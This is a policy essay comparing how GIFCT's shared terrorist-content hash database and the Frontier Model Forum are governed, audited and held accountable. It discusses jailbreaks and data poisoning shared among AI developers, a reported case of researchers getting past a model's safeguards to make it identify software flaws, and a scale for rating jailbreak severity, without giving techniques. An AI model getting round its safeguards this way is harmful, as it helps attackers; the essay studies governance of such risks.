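Some delay was reasonable. BSR suggested a three-to-five-year plan and warned that laws against holding terrorist material might prevent a full outside review. But more than five years have passed, and publishing minutes or counting appeals requires no change in the law. GIFCT has mostly adopted the recommendations for clearer rules and more consultation, but it has done much less about those that would let outsiders verify its work or vote on it.

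BSR kept working with GIFCT after its 2021 assessment. It helped review 11 platforms' human rights practices in 2024 and, according to GIFCT, helped train member companies in 2025. A consultancy that hopes for more work has a reason to go easy on its client. The 2021 assessment does not seem lenient, since it suggested taking half the votes from the companies that were paying for it. An auditor who returned every year would have a stronger reason to be lenient.

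### What the transparency reports contain

GIFCT's first transparency report, in 2019, was about 1,500 words long, and Douek found very little new in it. Later reports are much fuller. The one for 2024 gives the numbers of hashes and distinct items, the share under each label, the share on which members had left feedback, and members' reasons for removing entries. GIFCT published much the same kinds of figures for 2025. GIFCT (2022) also published detailed rules for entries, which would give an auditor a written standard to apply.

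These figures describe the database and say little about its effects. The chapter on hash sharing in the 2024 report has no figures for:

- posts that companies removed after a match
- appeals against those removals, or how many succeeded
- hashes contributed by each company
- matches that a person checked before the company acted
- errors found in an independent sample of entries

It does name 24 services, from Bitly to Zoom, but describes them as connected to the database "or in the process of integrating", so a reader can't tell which were using it.

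Even the published totals are hard to check. In its report for 2023, GIFCT put the number of distinct items at about 390,000. A year later it reported 408,000 and called this an increase of 38,000, which implies a starting figure of 370,000. The gap of 20,000 items may have an innocent explanation, such as a revision after members cleaned up their entries or a different counting method, but someone without access cannot find out.

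GIFCT may also have reduced some of its disclosure. The 2023 report has a section on requests from law enforcement, but the table of contents for the 2024 report lists no such section. Even a statement that GIFCT had received no requests would be useful to people who fear that governments will use the database to suppress speech.

GIFCT has a fair explanation for part of what is missing, since it lets members decide how to act on a match and may not know how many posts they remove. But it already requires members to publish regular transparency reports. It could require those reports to include matches, removals and successful appeals, with simpler rules for small companies, as BSR proposed.

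Lantern, a comparable programme for child safety, discloses more about its results. Companies use it to warn each other about accounts, links and behaviour connected with child sexual exploitation. According to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern 2025 transparency report*, the programme contributed to more than 350,000 enforcement actions by platforms that year. The Tech Coalition also names the companies that have enrolled but do not yet contribute regularly, including Patreon, Yubo and Zoom, which are all on GIFCT's list of connected or connecting services. If these companies can accept that disclosure in Lantern, it is hard to see why GIFCT could not ask for it too. However, the number of enforcement actions doesn't show how many were mistaken, so Lantern is a better model for reporting activity than accuracy.

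The GIFCT Transparency Working Group (2021), led jointly by Microsoft and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, recommended ways to make GIFCT more open. The groups GIFCT set up for 2026 deal instead with sharing signals, gaming and young people, and terrorist financing.

The closest thing to an outside review of the database was a 2024 working group led by researchers from START, an American terrorism research consortium. The group included member companies and experts from six government and civil society organisations, and it reported on how members used the database and how well its rules worked. GIFCT describes meetings and recommendations, but no test in which outsiders compared a sample of hashes with the original files. Such a group can learn what members think is wrong with the database, but it cannot measure errors they have not noticed.

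### Why a user cannot contest a hash

Suppose a woman who documents war crimes posts a militia's video of an execution on three services, with a caption naming the victims and asking for witnesses. A fourth company has already added a hash of the same video to GIFCT's shared database. The first service finds a match and removes her post. She appeals, a reviewer reads the caption, and the service restores the post.

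The hash is still in the database. At the time of BSR's assessment, only the company that had contributed a hash could remove it, and feedback from the service that restored the post doesn't oblige that company to act. The other two services may remove her video, and she would have to appeal to each separately.

Going to GIFCT would not help her. It has no copy of the video and no record of her account, and she is not allowed to search the database for the hash. She may not even know there was a match. Her appeal covers whether one service applied its own rules correctly to her post, and does not review the fourth company's decision.

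In this case the hash may be correct, because the militia did make the video as propaganda. Deleting the entry would help the militia's supporters spread it. She needs other services to learn that people also use the video as evidence, so that their reviewers check the caption before acting. If somebody had hashed a wedding song by mistake, the right remedy would be to delete the entry. A proper appeal system would have to handle both situations.

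Allison-Hope and colleagues suggested that the database automatically block a hash once enough members disputed it, until reviewers had checked it against the rules. A few careless or hostile members could then block correct entries during an attack. GIFCT could make this less likely by requiring a quick decision from someone who had seen the file, and by exempting emergency entries for the first few days. Users would still depend on companies to raise disputes for them, so Douek's proposal for a single appeal goes further.

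### The adult performers' lawsuit

In February 2022 a group of adult performers sued Meta and the company behind OnlyFans, a subscription site known mainly for pornography, in federal court in California. They alleged that OnlyFans had bribed Meta employees to put performers who promoted rival sites on a terrorist blacklist, and that this had suppressed those performers' posts on several platforms. They suspected that the GIFCT database was involved. Meta and OnlyFans denied the allegations, and GIFCT said it knew of no evidence for them.

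In November 2022 the judge refused to dismiss the claims against Meta. At that stage a court assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a valid claim, so the ruling does not show that anybody paid a bribe or misused the database, and the allegations remain unproven. Posts can also lose reach for many other reasons, including a platform's ordinary rules on nudity.

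The part of the claim about the database should have been easy to test. An independent examiner could have computed hashes of the performers' pictures and searched for them. A match would have shown which company added the entry and when. If neither the database nor the records of deleted entries contained a match, the examiner could have told the performers that the database was not to blame. GIFCT had no such examiner, so it could offer outsiders only its word. This secrecy also hurts the companies, because they cannot easily clear themselves of a false accusation.

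### Lost evidence of war crimes

Propaganda videos by armed groups may become evidence at a trial years later. The Syrian Archive preserves records of human rights abuses in Syria. It was in a long dispute with YouTube, which had deleted more than 100,000 of its videos by early 2020, according to Douek. GIFCT's hashes may not have caused those deletions, since YouTube has its own detection systems. But GIFCT's database could make such losses more complete. An investigator may still find a deleted video on another service, and a shared hash makes it more likely that this copy will disappear too.

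Companies sometimes keep content they remove, but Allison-Hope and colleagues wrote that American law lets them retain most of it for only 90 days unless they receive a valid legal request. An investigator may not learn that a video exists until long after that. But some people told BSR that companies held so much removed material that nobody could find the important parts.

Few of the people BSR consulted wanted GIFCT to run an archive itself. A single store of terrorist videos would be a target for hackers, and possessing it would be illegal in many countries. BSR recommended that GIFCT bring governments, companies and civil society together to seek a legal exception for material useful as evidence. The exception would also help auditors, who can't judge whether a hash is correct if nobody has kept the file.

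### Could a confidential auditor do the job?

GIFCT and its members have good reasons not to open the database to everyone. Terrorist groups could use a public list of hashes to test edited videos until one no longer matched. Information about matches and removed posts could expose users, including victims and witnesses. Distributing the files behind the hashes, or even holding them, may be a crime. BSR also mentioned the danger that governments might see low figures for some group and press companies to add more hashes.

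An auditor bound to confidentiality could see the hashes and publish only error rates and general findings, which would almost completely answer the objection about evasion. Privacy is also manageable. Checking whether an entry fits the rules requires the original file but not the uploader's name. Checking whether companies wrongly removed posts would require captions and some account details, which the auditor could read on the company's own systems without taking copies.

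An audit could use a small sample. Suppose an auditor draws 1,000 of the 408,000 distinct items at random, looks at the files and finds 20 that do not fit the rules. The estimated error rate would be 2%, plus or minus about 0.9 percentage points, or between 4,600 and 11,700 wrong items in the whole database. A few trained reviewers could check the sample in weeks, and repeating the audit each year would show whether accuracy was improving.

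The law on holding terrorist material is a more serious obstacle. An auditor can look at a file on a company's premises, but only if the company still has it. If the files for 300 of the 1,000 items no longer exist, the result covers only the other 700, and the 300 are probably older and more likely to be out of date. The auditor could at least publish the share of entries that nobody can now verify, and GIFCT could then decide whether services should keep acting on them.

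BSR suggested a workaround that GIFCT could use without any change in the law. An auditor could compare the hashes with an existing collection of known terrorist material, such as the one Tech Against Terrorism maintains. This would easily confirm many correct entries. It would be much less useful for finding mistakes, because a hash with no match could represent a pop song added by mistake or a terrorist video missing from the collection. BSR therefore thought a comprehensive review might have to wait for legal exceptions.

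Outsiders have scrutinised sensitive work before. The Internet Watch Foundation, which handles images that are illegal to possess, underwent a human rights audit published in 2013. The audit found the foundation's appeals process and the independence of its inspections "insufficiently robust". The Global Network Initiative (GNI), in which technology companies make commitments on privacy and free expression, published a 115-page report on independent assessments of 11 members, including Facebook, according to Media Rights Agenda's *GNI Publishes Assessment Report of Member Companies*.

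GNI also shows how such assessments can fail. Douek recounts that they had not revealed how much data many members were collecting and sharing with the US government, which became public only through Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had helped to found GNI, resigned over this. An auditor who sees only what companies volunteer can give them a good report because it has not seen the evidence against them. GIFCT's auditor would need to choose the sample, demand the records behind it and publicly report any company's refusal to cooperate. Someone other than the board should also appoint the auditor, or the companies could replace one whose findings they disliked.

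A confidential audit would therefore address most of the arguments for secrecy. It would not solve the legal problem of missing files. The public would also have to trust the auditor instead of the companies, though that would still be a large improvement if the auditor had no stake in the result.

### What Australia obtained by legal demand

A regulator can require disclosure without the companies' consent. In March 2024 Australia's eSafety Commissioner, which enforces the country's online safety law, sent legal notices requiring Google, Meta, WhatsApp, X, Telegram and Reddit to explain what they were doing about terrorist and violent extremist material. The recipients included three of GIFCT's four founding companies, or their owners.

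A year later, the commissioner published findings that named companies and described their practices. Google, for instance, disclosed that users had sent it 258 reports of suspected terrorist material made with its AI model Gemini. It used hash matching to catch child abuse images made with Gemini, but not to catch terrorist material. A GIFCT report that lists Google among the connected or connecting services would not show this gap, because a company can use hashes on one product and not on another.

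The notices also carried a penalty, and the commissioner fined Telegram about A$960,000 for answering roughly five months late. Telegram was not a GIFCT member, and GIFCT could have done nothing about the delay. The notices therefore met all three parts of Bovens's test, unlike GIFCT's advisory committee.

However, the commissioner mainly asked whether companies did enough to find and remove terrorist material. Someone whose news report had been removed would learn little from the answers. The notices also went to individual companies, so they did not test the entries in the shared database. A regulator with similar powers could cover both by requiring each company to report how many matching posts it removed, how many it restored on appeal and whether it then corrected the hash.

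## How the Frontier Model Forum is governed

Most of the companies in the FMF had already been involved in GIFCT. Microsoft and Google, which owns YouTube, helped to found both bodies. Meta, another GIFCT founder, later joined the FMF, as did Amazon, which owns Twitch. In 2026 these four companies or their subsidiaries hold four of the five seats on GIFCT's board.

The FMF's executive director, Chris Meserole, had worked with GIFCT as an outside expert. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Meet Chris Meserole*, he co-led GIFCT's working group on recommendation algorithms and violent extremism and belonged to the Christchurch Call's advisory network. He and the companies must have had a fair idea of the complaints a body like the FMF would attract.

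### From four members to six

When Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the FMF on 26 July 2023, they had not yet settled its charter, governance or funding. The FMF promised in its launch text to settle them through a working group and an executive board, and to consult civil society and governments "in the coming weeks". Reuters (2023) reported Meserole's appointment as director on 25 October, three months after the launch, whereas GIFCT had taken three years to get a full-time director.

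The founders also asked the FMF to support AI applications for problems such as climate change and cancer. By September 2024 it had dropped that task and limited its aims to safety-related best practices, research and information sharing.

Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) in May 2024, bringing the membership to six companies. To join, they had to show that they were deploying frontier models or building towards them, and that they had a record of putting safety measures into development. The FMF's May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, lists the same six members. In November 2026 the FMF released a method for rating jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* includes statements of support from executives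 at five members but none from Meta. The lack of a statement is poor evidence that Meta has lost interest in the FMF, let alone left it.

Several important developers do not belong to the FMF, including Elon Musk's company xAI and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a yearly rating of how open AI developers are, covered all three for the first time that year. Futurism noted in 2023 that xAI and Meta were absent from the FMF. Of the two, only Meta has since joined. The FMF has not said whether xAI ever applied.

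The Chinese companies' absence is easier to understand. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) describes three members using the FMF to share information about Chinese competitors that extract results from the members' models. Admitting those competitors would be awkward for the FMF, and they have little reason to apply. GIFCT, by contrast, eventually admitted TikTok despite the political trouble over its Chinese parent company.

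### One company, one director

Each voting member of the FMF appoints one director, whereas most GIFCT members have no board seat. The founders hold four of the FMF's six seats. If the board decides by simple majority, they can win any vote on which they agree until two more companies join as voting members.

This is fairer among the companies than GIFCT's arrangement, but it leaves nobody inside the FMF to check the board, because every member company sits on it. GIFCT's elected directors can lose their seats if the other members are unhappy with them.

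Four of the five voting directors in the FMF's first year came from the founding companies. The fifth was almost certainly Meserole, since the tax return that Siviq hosts lists him as both a director and an officer. So the only director the FMF did not count as independent was probably the only one who did not work for a member company. The later roster in the annual report lists only the six company representatives. Meserole may have lost his vote, or the FMF may have left him off the list.

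Most of the Frontier Model Forum's six directors work on policy. The Forum lists Anthropic's head of global affairs, OpenAI's head of national security policy, Google DeepMind's head of frontier policy and public affairs, and Meta's director of AI policy and governance. Microsoft appointed its chief responsible AI officer to the board, and Amazon appointed a director from its cloud business. None of the six has a job title as a safety researcher or security engineer.

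A board doesn't need to design tests itself, and the members' technical staff take part in the FMF's working groups. But several directors also manage their employers' relations with governments, so they have a reason to prefer recommendations that would be convenient for their employers if a regulator adopted them. The FMF reported that it keeps minutes of board meetings, which might show whether directors favor such recommendations. In its latest terms, GIFCT promises its advisers summaries of its own board minutes, but the FMF has no comparable advisory committee.

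Company directors gave the FMF about an hour a week in its first year and took no pay from it, just like GIFCT's directors.

### What the members pay

The FMF does not publish its fees, but its revenue fits a flat charge of $500,000 a year for each company. Its revenue was $2 million in the year to June 2024, when it had four members for all but the last few weeks, and $3 million in the following year, when it had six. At the end of the first year it was owed exactly $500,000. GIFCT, by contrast, has asked for contributions scaled to each company's revenue.

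If the fee is flat, no company can claim more influence because it pays more, and losing one member would cut the FMF's income by a sixth. But $500,000 is trivial for Google and a lot of money for a young company. Members must also promise financial support for at least three years, which would come to $1.5 million at that rate. This makes the FMF's income more predictable for a while. If the founders' commitments ran from the launch, they ended in July 2026.

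The FMF spent about half of its first year's income. Its net assets in June 2024 would have covered roughly 11 months of spending at the same rate, but about half of those assets consisted of the $500,000 it had not yet received. GIFCT's net assets at the end of 2024 would have covered nearly 18 months of its own spending. Pay was the FMF's largest expense. It spent $288,172 on its executive director, who started in October 2023 and so had worked for about nine months of the financial year. This was slightly more than GIFCT paid its director for the whole of 2024. Programmes took 55% of the FMF's spending in the 2024 financial year and 61% in the next, according to its annual report, which gives no dollar figure for either year.

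No independent accountant audited or reviewed the FMF's first-year accounts, and it had no whistleblower policy. It told the IRS that it had spent the year writing its basic policies, which is a fair excuse for a new organisation with two or three staff. A whistleblower policy would also have done little for the people most likely to see something dangerous, because they work for the member companies.

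### Who may join

The FMF has rewritten its admission rules since its launch. The first column below comes from the statement by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, and OpenAI. The second comes from the FMF's membership page as of June 2025 and the definition the FMF still used in September 2026.

| | July 2023 | Later rules |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | Exceeds the most advanced existing models | Outperforms all other models in wide deployment for at least 12 months |
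| Ability | Develops and deploys such models | Has the expertise and resources to develop or deploy them at scale |
| Safety | "Strong commitment" | Published guidelines, internal reviews and support for outside research |
| Contribution | Joins in and supports the FMF | Joins in and pays for at least three years |

The original 2023 definition was almost unusable because it would have excluded most of the founders most of the time. If the best model in wide use a year ago scored 60 on a set of tests and the best today scores 90, the 2023 definition would require a new model to score above 90, while the later one would admit a company whose model scored 65. The FMF says it chose the broader definition to include more companies that could contribute.

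The definition still leaves a lot to judgement. The FMF may compare models on ordinary benchmarks or on tests of dangerous capabilities, and a model can do well on one and badly on the other. Laws use a simpler measure, the number of calculations performed during training. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining frontier model*, gives the thresholds as 10^25 in the European Union and 10^26 in California and New York. A company can check for itself whether a model meets these thresholds, but computing power is only a rough guide to ability. An efficiently trained model could beat last year's best and still fall below the legal threshold.

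The safety requirements are more specific than the 2023 promise of commitment. An applicant must:

- publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and to society
- publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks
- show that it reviews the safety of its models throughout their life, and that a review may delay or suspend deployment
- show that it supports safety research, including third-party evaluations and independent studies of AI's effects on society

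Outsiders can check the first two. The third is the most important, but the company only has to show that a review could stop a release, not that one ever has. GIFCT asks for regular transparency reports with data, which the FMF does not require for admission.

The FMF does not say who judges the evidence. It gives companies that want to join an email address but does not describe the procedure, though its tax return mentions an application process. Presumably the board or the member companies decide, which is much the same thing because every member has a director on the board. Even if Meserole made the decision, he would answer to that board. An applicant's competitors therefore make the final decision, as they do at GIFCT, where at least the board's vote on applicants is a matter of record.

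The FMF also has not published a rule for suspending or expelling a member, though its bylaws may contain one. If a member withdrew its safety guidelines from public view, it would no longer meet the test for joining, but the published rules specify no consequence. The other five might hesitate to act anyway, since they would lose a contributor and whatever information it shared. GIFCT's directors faced a similar choice over X and left it on the board.

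### The promised advisory board

In July 2023 the Frontier Model Forum said it would establish an advisory board "over the coming months" to help guide its strategy and priorities. It repeated the promise that October in *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*. In September 2024, 14 months after the forum launched, its "about" page still described the board in the future tense, as a "global advisory board" of leaders from academia, civil society and elsewhere.

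By September 2026 the Frontier Model Forum had removed that sentence from the page. The FMF gave no reason for the cut and left the rest of the passage on governance almost unchanged. Its annual report for 2024 and 2025 lists six directors and no advisers. There is no sign that the advisory board ever met or had any members, so the FMF seems to have dropped the plan without announcing it. GIFCT's advisory committee had its faults, but GIFCT named 21 members nine months after announcing the plan for the committee.

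The FMF may have had practical reasons. It was very small, and members might have been reluctant to discuss their models' weaknesses in front of outsiders. It also gets advice in other ways. Its biology group met every two months with experts from inside and outside the companies, and the FMF has invited public comments on its jailbreak ratings until 21 December 2026. These arrangements help with technical questions. A biologist at a workshop can tell the FMF that a test is badly designed, but has no regular opportunity to ask why it chose biology over some other risk, or why a company with a poor record is still a member.

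Outsiders did have a formal role in the AI Safety Fund, a separate research fund. The four founders and several philanthropists paid for it, and the Meridian Institute, an outside nonprofit, ran it with help from an advisory committee of independent experts, company experts and experienced grantmakers. The companies were therefore able to give outsiders a formal role when they wanted to. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the FMF took over the fund. The FMF's annual report mentions no advisory committee under the new arrangement.

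### What competitors may agree on

Six competitors that meet in private to discuss their products run a legal risk because Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Felstead (2026) explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal without weighing their benefits. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits for competition against the harms. An agreement that lowers the risk of a catastrophe but also reduces competition is hard to judge by that test, because greater safety is not in itself a benefit for competition.

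Suppose Anthropic finds a prompt that makes several companies' models write working malware, and it warns the other five members. If each company then repairs its own model on its own schedule, they still compete as before, so the legal risk is fairly low. If the six instead agree not to release new models until all of them have fixed the problem, that might be safer, but it holds back products that customers could otherwise have bought. Felstead thinks a coordinated pause could be the most useful safety measure available, but that a court could easily see it as an illegal restriction of output.

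A company can usually pause by itself without legal trouble, because the antitrust violation at issue requires an agreement. OpenAI's charter shows how easily an agreement can arise. OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. OpenAI could decide to stop on its own, but assisting would presumably need the other company's consent, which could turn the promise into an agreement between competitors.

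Sharing information can also break the law, even without price fixing. ProMarket raised this concern about Project Glasswing, in which about 40 companies share technical data and have access to an advanced AI model. It also warned that a court might treat the exclusion of other companies as a collective refusal to deal. The same argument could apply to the FMF if access to its warnings became important for competing. The FMF therefore has a legal reason to publish objective admission criteria and to be cautious about expelling members.

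The effect on the FMF's design is clearest in its information-sharing agreement of March 2025. According to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the members' experts and lawyers spent about a year defining its scope and legal protections. Sharing is voluntary and covers only vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The FMF also limits how recipients may use the information. A company warned about a jailbreak may use the warning to test and repair its own models, but not to tell customers that a rival's model is unsafe. GIFCT similarly lets each company decide what to do about a match, so its members do not jointly decide to ban anyone.

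American companies have had less official guidance on collaborating with competitors since December 2024, when the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on the subject. One of the agencies' reasons, according to *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission Regarding Guidance* (2026) by the technology think tank ITIF, was that the guidelines, written in 2000, failed to address technologies such as AI. In 2026 the agencies were consulting on a replacement.

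It is unclear how much competition law deters cooperation between AI companies. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of an investigation may prevent even clearly beneficial cooperation. He suggests that competition law may explain why OpenAI and Anthropic used only released models when they evaluated each other's models in 2025. The International Center for Law & Economics repeated this example to regulators in 2026. But companies also have a commercial reason not to show competitors their unreleased models. And legal uncertainty did not stop three FMF members from working together against the copying of their models, which threatens their income. Sharing signs of copying is similar to banks warning each other about fraud, but jointly deciding to cut off a particular customer would carry much more legal risk.

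Congress could reduce the uncertainty. An existing law on joint research guarantees that courts will judge qualifying projects under the rule of reason, and it limits successful plaintiffs to their actual losses instead of the usual three times that amount. The law does not cover agreements to restrict output, so it would not protect a joint pause. Felstead proposes a narrow exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger, with a time limit and outside review. He also suggests copying the exemption that Congress gave companies in 2015 for sharing information about cyber threats. Even without a new law, the FMF's members could ask the Justice Department for its view of a particular plan before carrying it out.

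Competition law therefore largely explains why the FMF shares information so narrowly and publishes advice instead of binding its members. It does not explain why the FMF has no outside advisers. GIFCT's members also compete with each other, but GIFCT gave the chair of its advisory committee a seat at board meetings. Having an outsider at meetings might even reassure a regulator that the companies were discussing safety and not prices.

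## What the Frontier Model Forum does and how it answers for it

The FMF runs a private channel through which its members warn each other about dangers in their models. It also publishes reports on managing severe risks and funds outside research, and since November 2026 it has offered a scale for rating jailbreaks. Outsiders can judge the reports and the scale, but they know very little about the warnings, even though exchanging them is the part of the FMF's work that only a group of developers could do.

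### Warnings among six companies

Under the agreement of March 2025, members may share three kinds of information. The examples come from the Frontier Model Forum.

| Kind of information | Examples |
|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks, or "data poisoning", in which someone plants harmful material in a model's training data |
| Threats | People or groups trying to gain unauthorised access to a model, and the methods they use |
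| Capabilities of concern | Signs that a model could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or act autonomously |

Only the six members receive the warnings. The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief lists nine permitted uses of them, all related to safety or security, such as generating training examples that correct a known gap in a model's safety. This limit could be hard to enforce, because competitors can also use a warning about a new capability to judge how advanced the sender's models are. The Forum's public documents do not name anyone who checks that recipients keep to the permitted uses.

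The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that members had "successfully shared" all three kinds of information, including "jailbreak repositories". It did not say how many warnings were shared, how many companies sent them or how many problems were fixed. The May brief called the first year's results "promising" and credited the sharing with "concrete safety and security improvements", but described none of them.

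The FMF has good reasons to keep the content of warnings secret, because attackers could use a working jailbreak and the companies want to protect their intellectual property. Neither reason applies to totals. GIFCT publishes the number of hashes in its database and the share under each label. If the FMF published a count of warnings, members might send trivial ones to raise it, so the time companies take to fix a reported flaw would be a better measure.

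The FMF plans to try sharing warnings with developers outside its membership. Until it does, xAI and every smaller developer will go without them, although a jailbreak that works on members' models may also work on theirs. GIFCT had a similar problem when its board kept TikTok out.

Governments don't receive the warnings through the FMF either. Its founders gave it a mandate in 2023 to share information with governments and other stakeholders, but in May 2026 it was still exploring how. Many developers already have their own voluntary channels with the US government, as Meserole (2026) told Congress in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, so officials may learn of some dangers anyway.

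The FMF also advises against rules that would require a company to report a warning to a regulator if it shares that warning. It argues that such rules would make companies share less, and that near misses are better suited to voluntary channels. This is plausible, but voluntary reporting lets each company decide whether to tell a regulator about a near miss. The FMF could reduce the problem by sending regulators periodic summaries that don't name companies.

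### Sharing information about copied models

In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the FMF to detect "adversarial distillation". This is when a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher" model, on a large scale and in breach of the terms of service. FDD, a Washington think tank, called the cooperation a "strong first step" and wanted more explicit government oversight (FDD, 2026).

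The cooperation seems to have been limited. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes Meserole saying that FMF members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". He blamed competition law. His account is consistent with Bloomberg's report, which was about detection, but it means legal fears constrained the companies even where their own income was at stake.

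This work has a real safety rationale, because a student model can acquire the teacher's abilities without its safeguards. Meserole warned that criminals can use such a model freely once somebody releases it. But the companies would want to stop the copying even if it were harmless. One could separate the two motives by checking whether members would warn each other as readily about a careful American start-up that copied their models as they do about Chinese competitors.

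Two senators and two representatives introduced a bill in July 2026 that would make cooperation much easier. It would protect companies that share information in good faith about listed dangers, including distillation by China and three other countries. It would also let them jointly delay a model's development or release if they notified the Justice Department first. If sued, the companies would have to prove their good faith. The Just Security article supports the bill and was written by people who had developed a proposal on the subject through the Law Reform Institute. If the bill passed, the FMF's members could jointly decide what reaches the market, and the FMF's lack of outside oversight would matter much more.

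### Technical reports and research grants

Many of the FMF's reports concern "frontier AI frameworks", the published rules by which a company decides when a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes how they work. A company identifies a serious risk, such as a model that can carry out advanced cyberattacks. It then sets a threshold of ability, tests its models and adds safeguards if a model reaches the threshold. All six FMF members have published frameworks that cover advanced cyber threats.

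Experts can help decide how to test a model, but how much risk the public should accept for a more useful one is a political question. The FMF recognised this in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), where it wrote that settling such trade-offs "requires inclusive public discourse". Yet it has no regular place for that discussion because it never set up the advisory board it promised.

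The AI Safety Fund pays researchers outside the companies. Meserole told Congress in June 2026 that the FMF had allocated more than $10 million for security research and evaluations, over three times its revenue for the 2025 financial year. The fund began its first round of grants in April 2024, and the FMF announced new grantees in December 2025.

Since June 2025 the FMF has managed the fund itself. If a university team uses a grant to show that one member's safeguards are weak, its next application will go to an organisation with one of that company's executives on its board. The FMF might well approve the application, but the team could reasonably worry that it won't. Outsiders can see who received grants but not which applicants the fund turned down, or why. Restoring a selection committee with a majority of independent experts would deal with most of the problem.

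### From a disputed jailbreak to a rating scale

The rating scale grew out of a dispute involving two FMF members, Anthropic and Amazon. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of a new model, Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, for selected partners. Three days later, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government barred foreign nationals from using either version after learning that Amazon researchers could get past Fable's safeguards and make it identify software flaws. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly, so it suspended both models for everyone. A group of US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved it on 26 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's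 chief executive had raised concerns with the White House.

The FMF's agreement covers exactly this type of finding. But sharing is voluntary, and the limits on use apply to companies that receive a warning, so the agreement neither required Amazon to go through the FMF nor stopped it from approaching the government.

Anthropic said that many weaker models could find the same flaws, while officials took the jailbreak more seriously. The two sides had no common scale. According to Politico's *White House Works With Anthropic on AI Model Security Rules* (2026), they then began working on one that could guide government intervention. Anthropic also began drafting an industry scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and published an early version. The FMF's Version 1.0, released in November, has very similar categories:

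| Question | Anthropic's draft | FMF Version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Capability gain | Capability gain |
| How many kinds of attack does it help with? | Breadth of capability gain | Capability scope |
| How easily can someone turn it into an attack? | Ease of weaponization | Ease of deployment |
| How easily can someone find the technique? | Discoverability | Ease of discovery |

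In Anthropic's draft, the scores add up to a level from 0 to 4. Assessors may raise the level if the sum understates the danger, but they may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets level 0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw before it was known would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would rate zero today because every security scanner can detect Log4Shell.

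Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools makes sense, because a jailbreak adds little danger if attackers can already do the same thing elsewhere. But Anthropic's draft counts other AI models as existing tools, so each powerful release lowers the rating of later jailbreaks that unlock the same ability, even as the public's total risk grows. The method also favours Anthropic's side of the June dispute, since the draft would probably have given Amazon's finding a zero if Anthropic's tests were right. This is a good reason for people outside the industry to help choose the method, though it doesn't make the method wrong.

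The Frontier Model Forum plans to check whether different assessors reach similar ratings, an important test for any scale. It will review the public comments "in consultation with our members", so its member companies will have a say in which criticisms of their scale it accepts.

Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, compared the FMF's scale to CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Adam Gleave and his co-authors write that companies dispute the severity of researchers' findings, set their own timetables for fixing them and don't guarantee to act at all. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many developers. A common scale like the FMF's could narrow the disputes over severity, but a rating does not by itself give a company a deadline or a duty to act.

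### Three claims and the evidence for them

The Frontier Model Forum claims on its website that it "provides public benefits related to AI safety and security" and "does not engage in lobbying". It also says it is "committed to working collaboratively with stakeholders".

Anyone can read the FMF's reports and criticise its rating scale, so we have decent evidence that they bring some public benefit. The warnings may well do more good, since a company can repair a flaw before anyone exploits it, but the public has to rely on the FMF's own account of them.

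The claim about lobbying is probably true in a narrow sense. The FMF's first tax return supports it, and Meserole told the House committee that he would not advocate specific policy measures. But he recommended that policymakers strengthen existing information channels instead of creating new ones. He also asked for clearer guidance on competition law, export controls and when information that companies voluntarily give agencies might become public. These requests are reasonable, and he didn't ask for votes on a particular bill, but they would all be convenient for the FMF's members. An organisation can influence policy a good deal without lobbying, and the members can also lobby for themselves.

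The FMF clearly works with the US government. It presented its views on information sharing at a workshop of the government's standards institute, NIST, in May 2026. There is less evidence that it works with civil society, and it consists mainly of expert meetings and invitations to comment. These show that the FMF listens to outsiders, but not that it changes anything as a result. The FMF could easily show whether the current consultation has any effect by publishing the comments it received after 21 December, with a reply to each main point.

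Congress comes closest of any outside body to holding the FMF accountable. A committee can question the FMF's director in public, and Congress can change the law. But the June hearing covered AI security in general, and occasional hearings are a weak substitute for someone with a regular right to ask what the FMF has done.

### Does it need less oversight than GIFCT?

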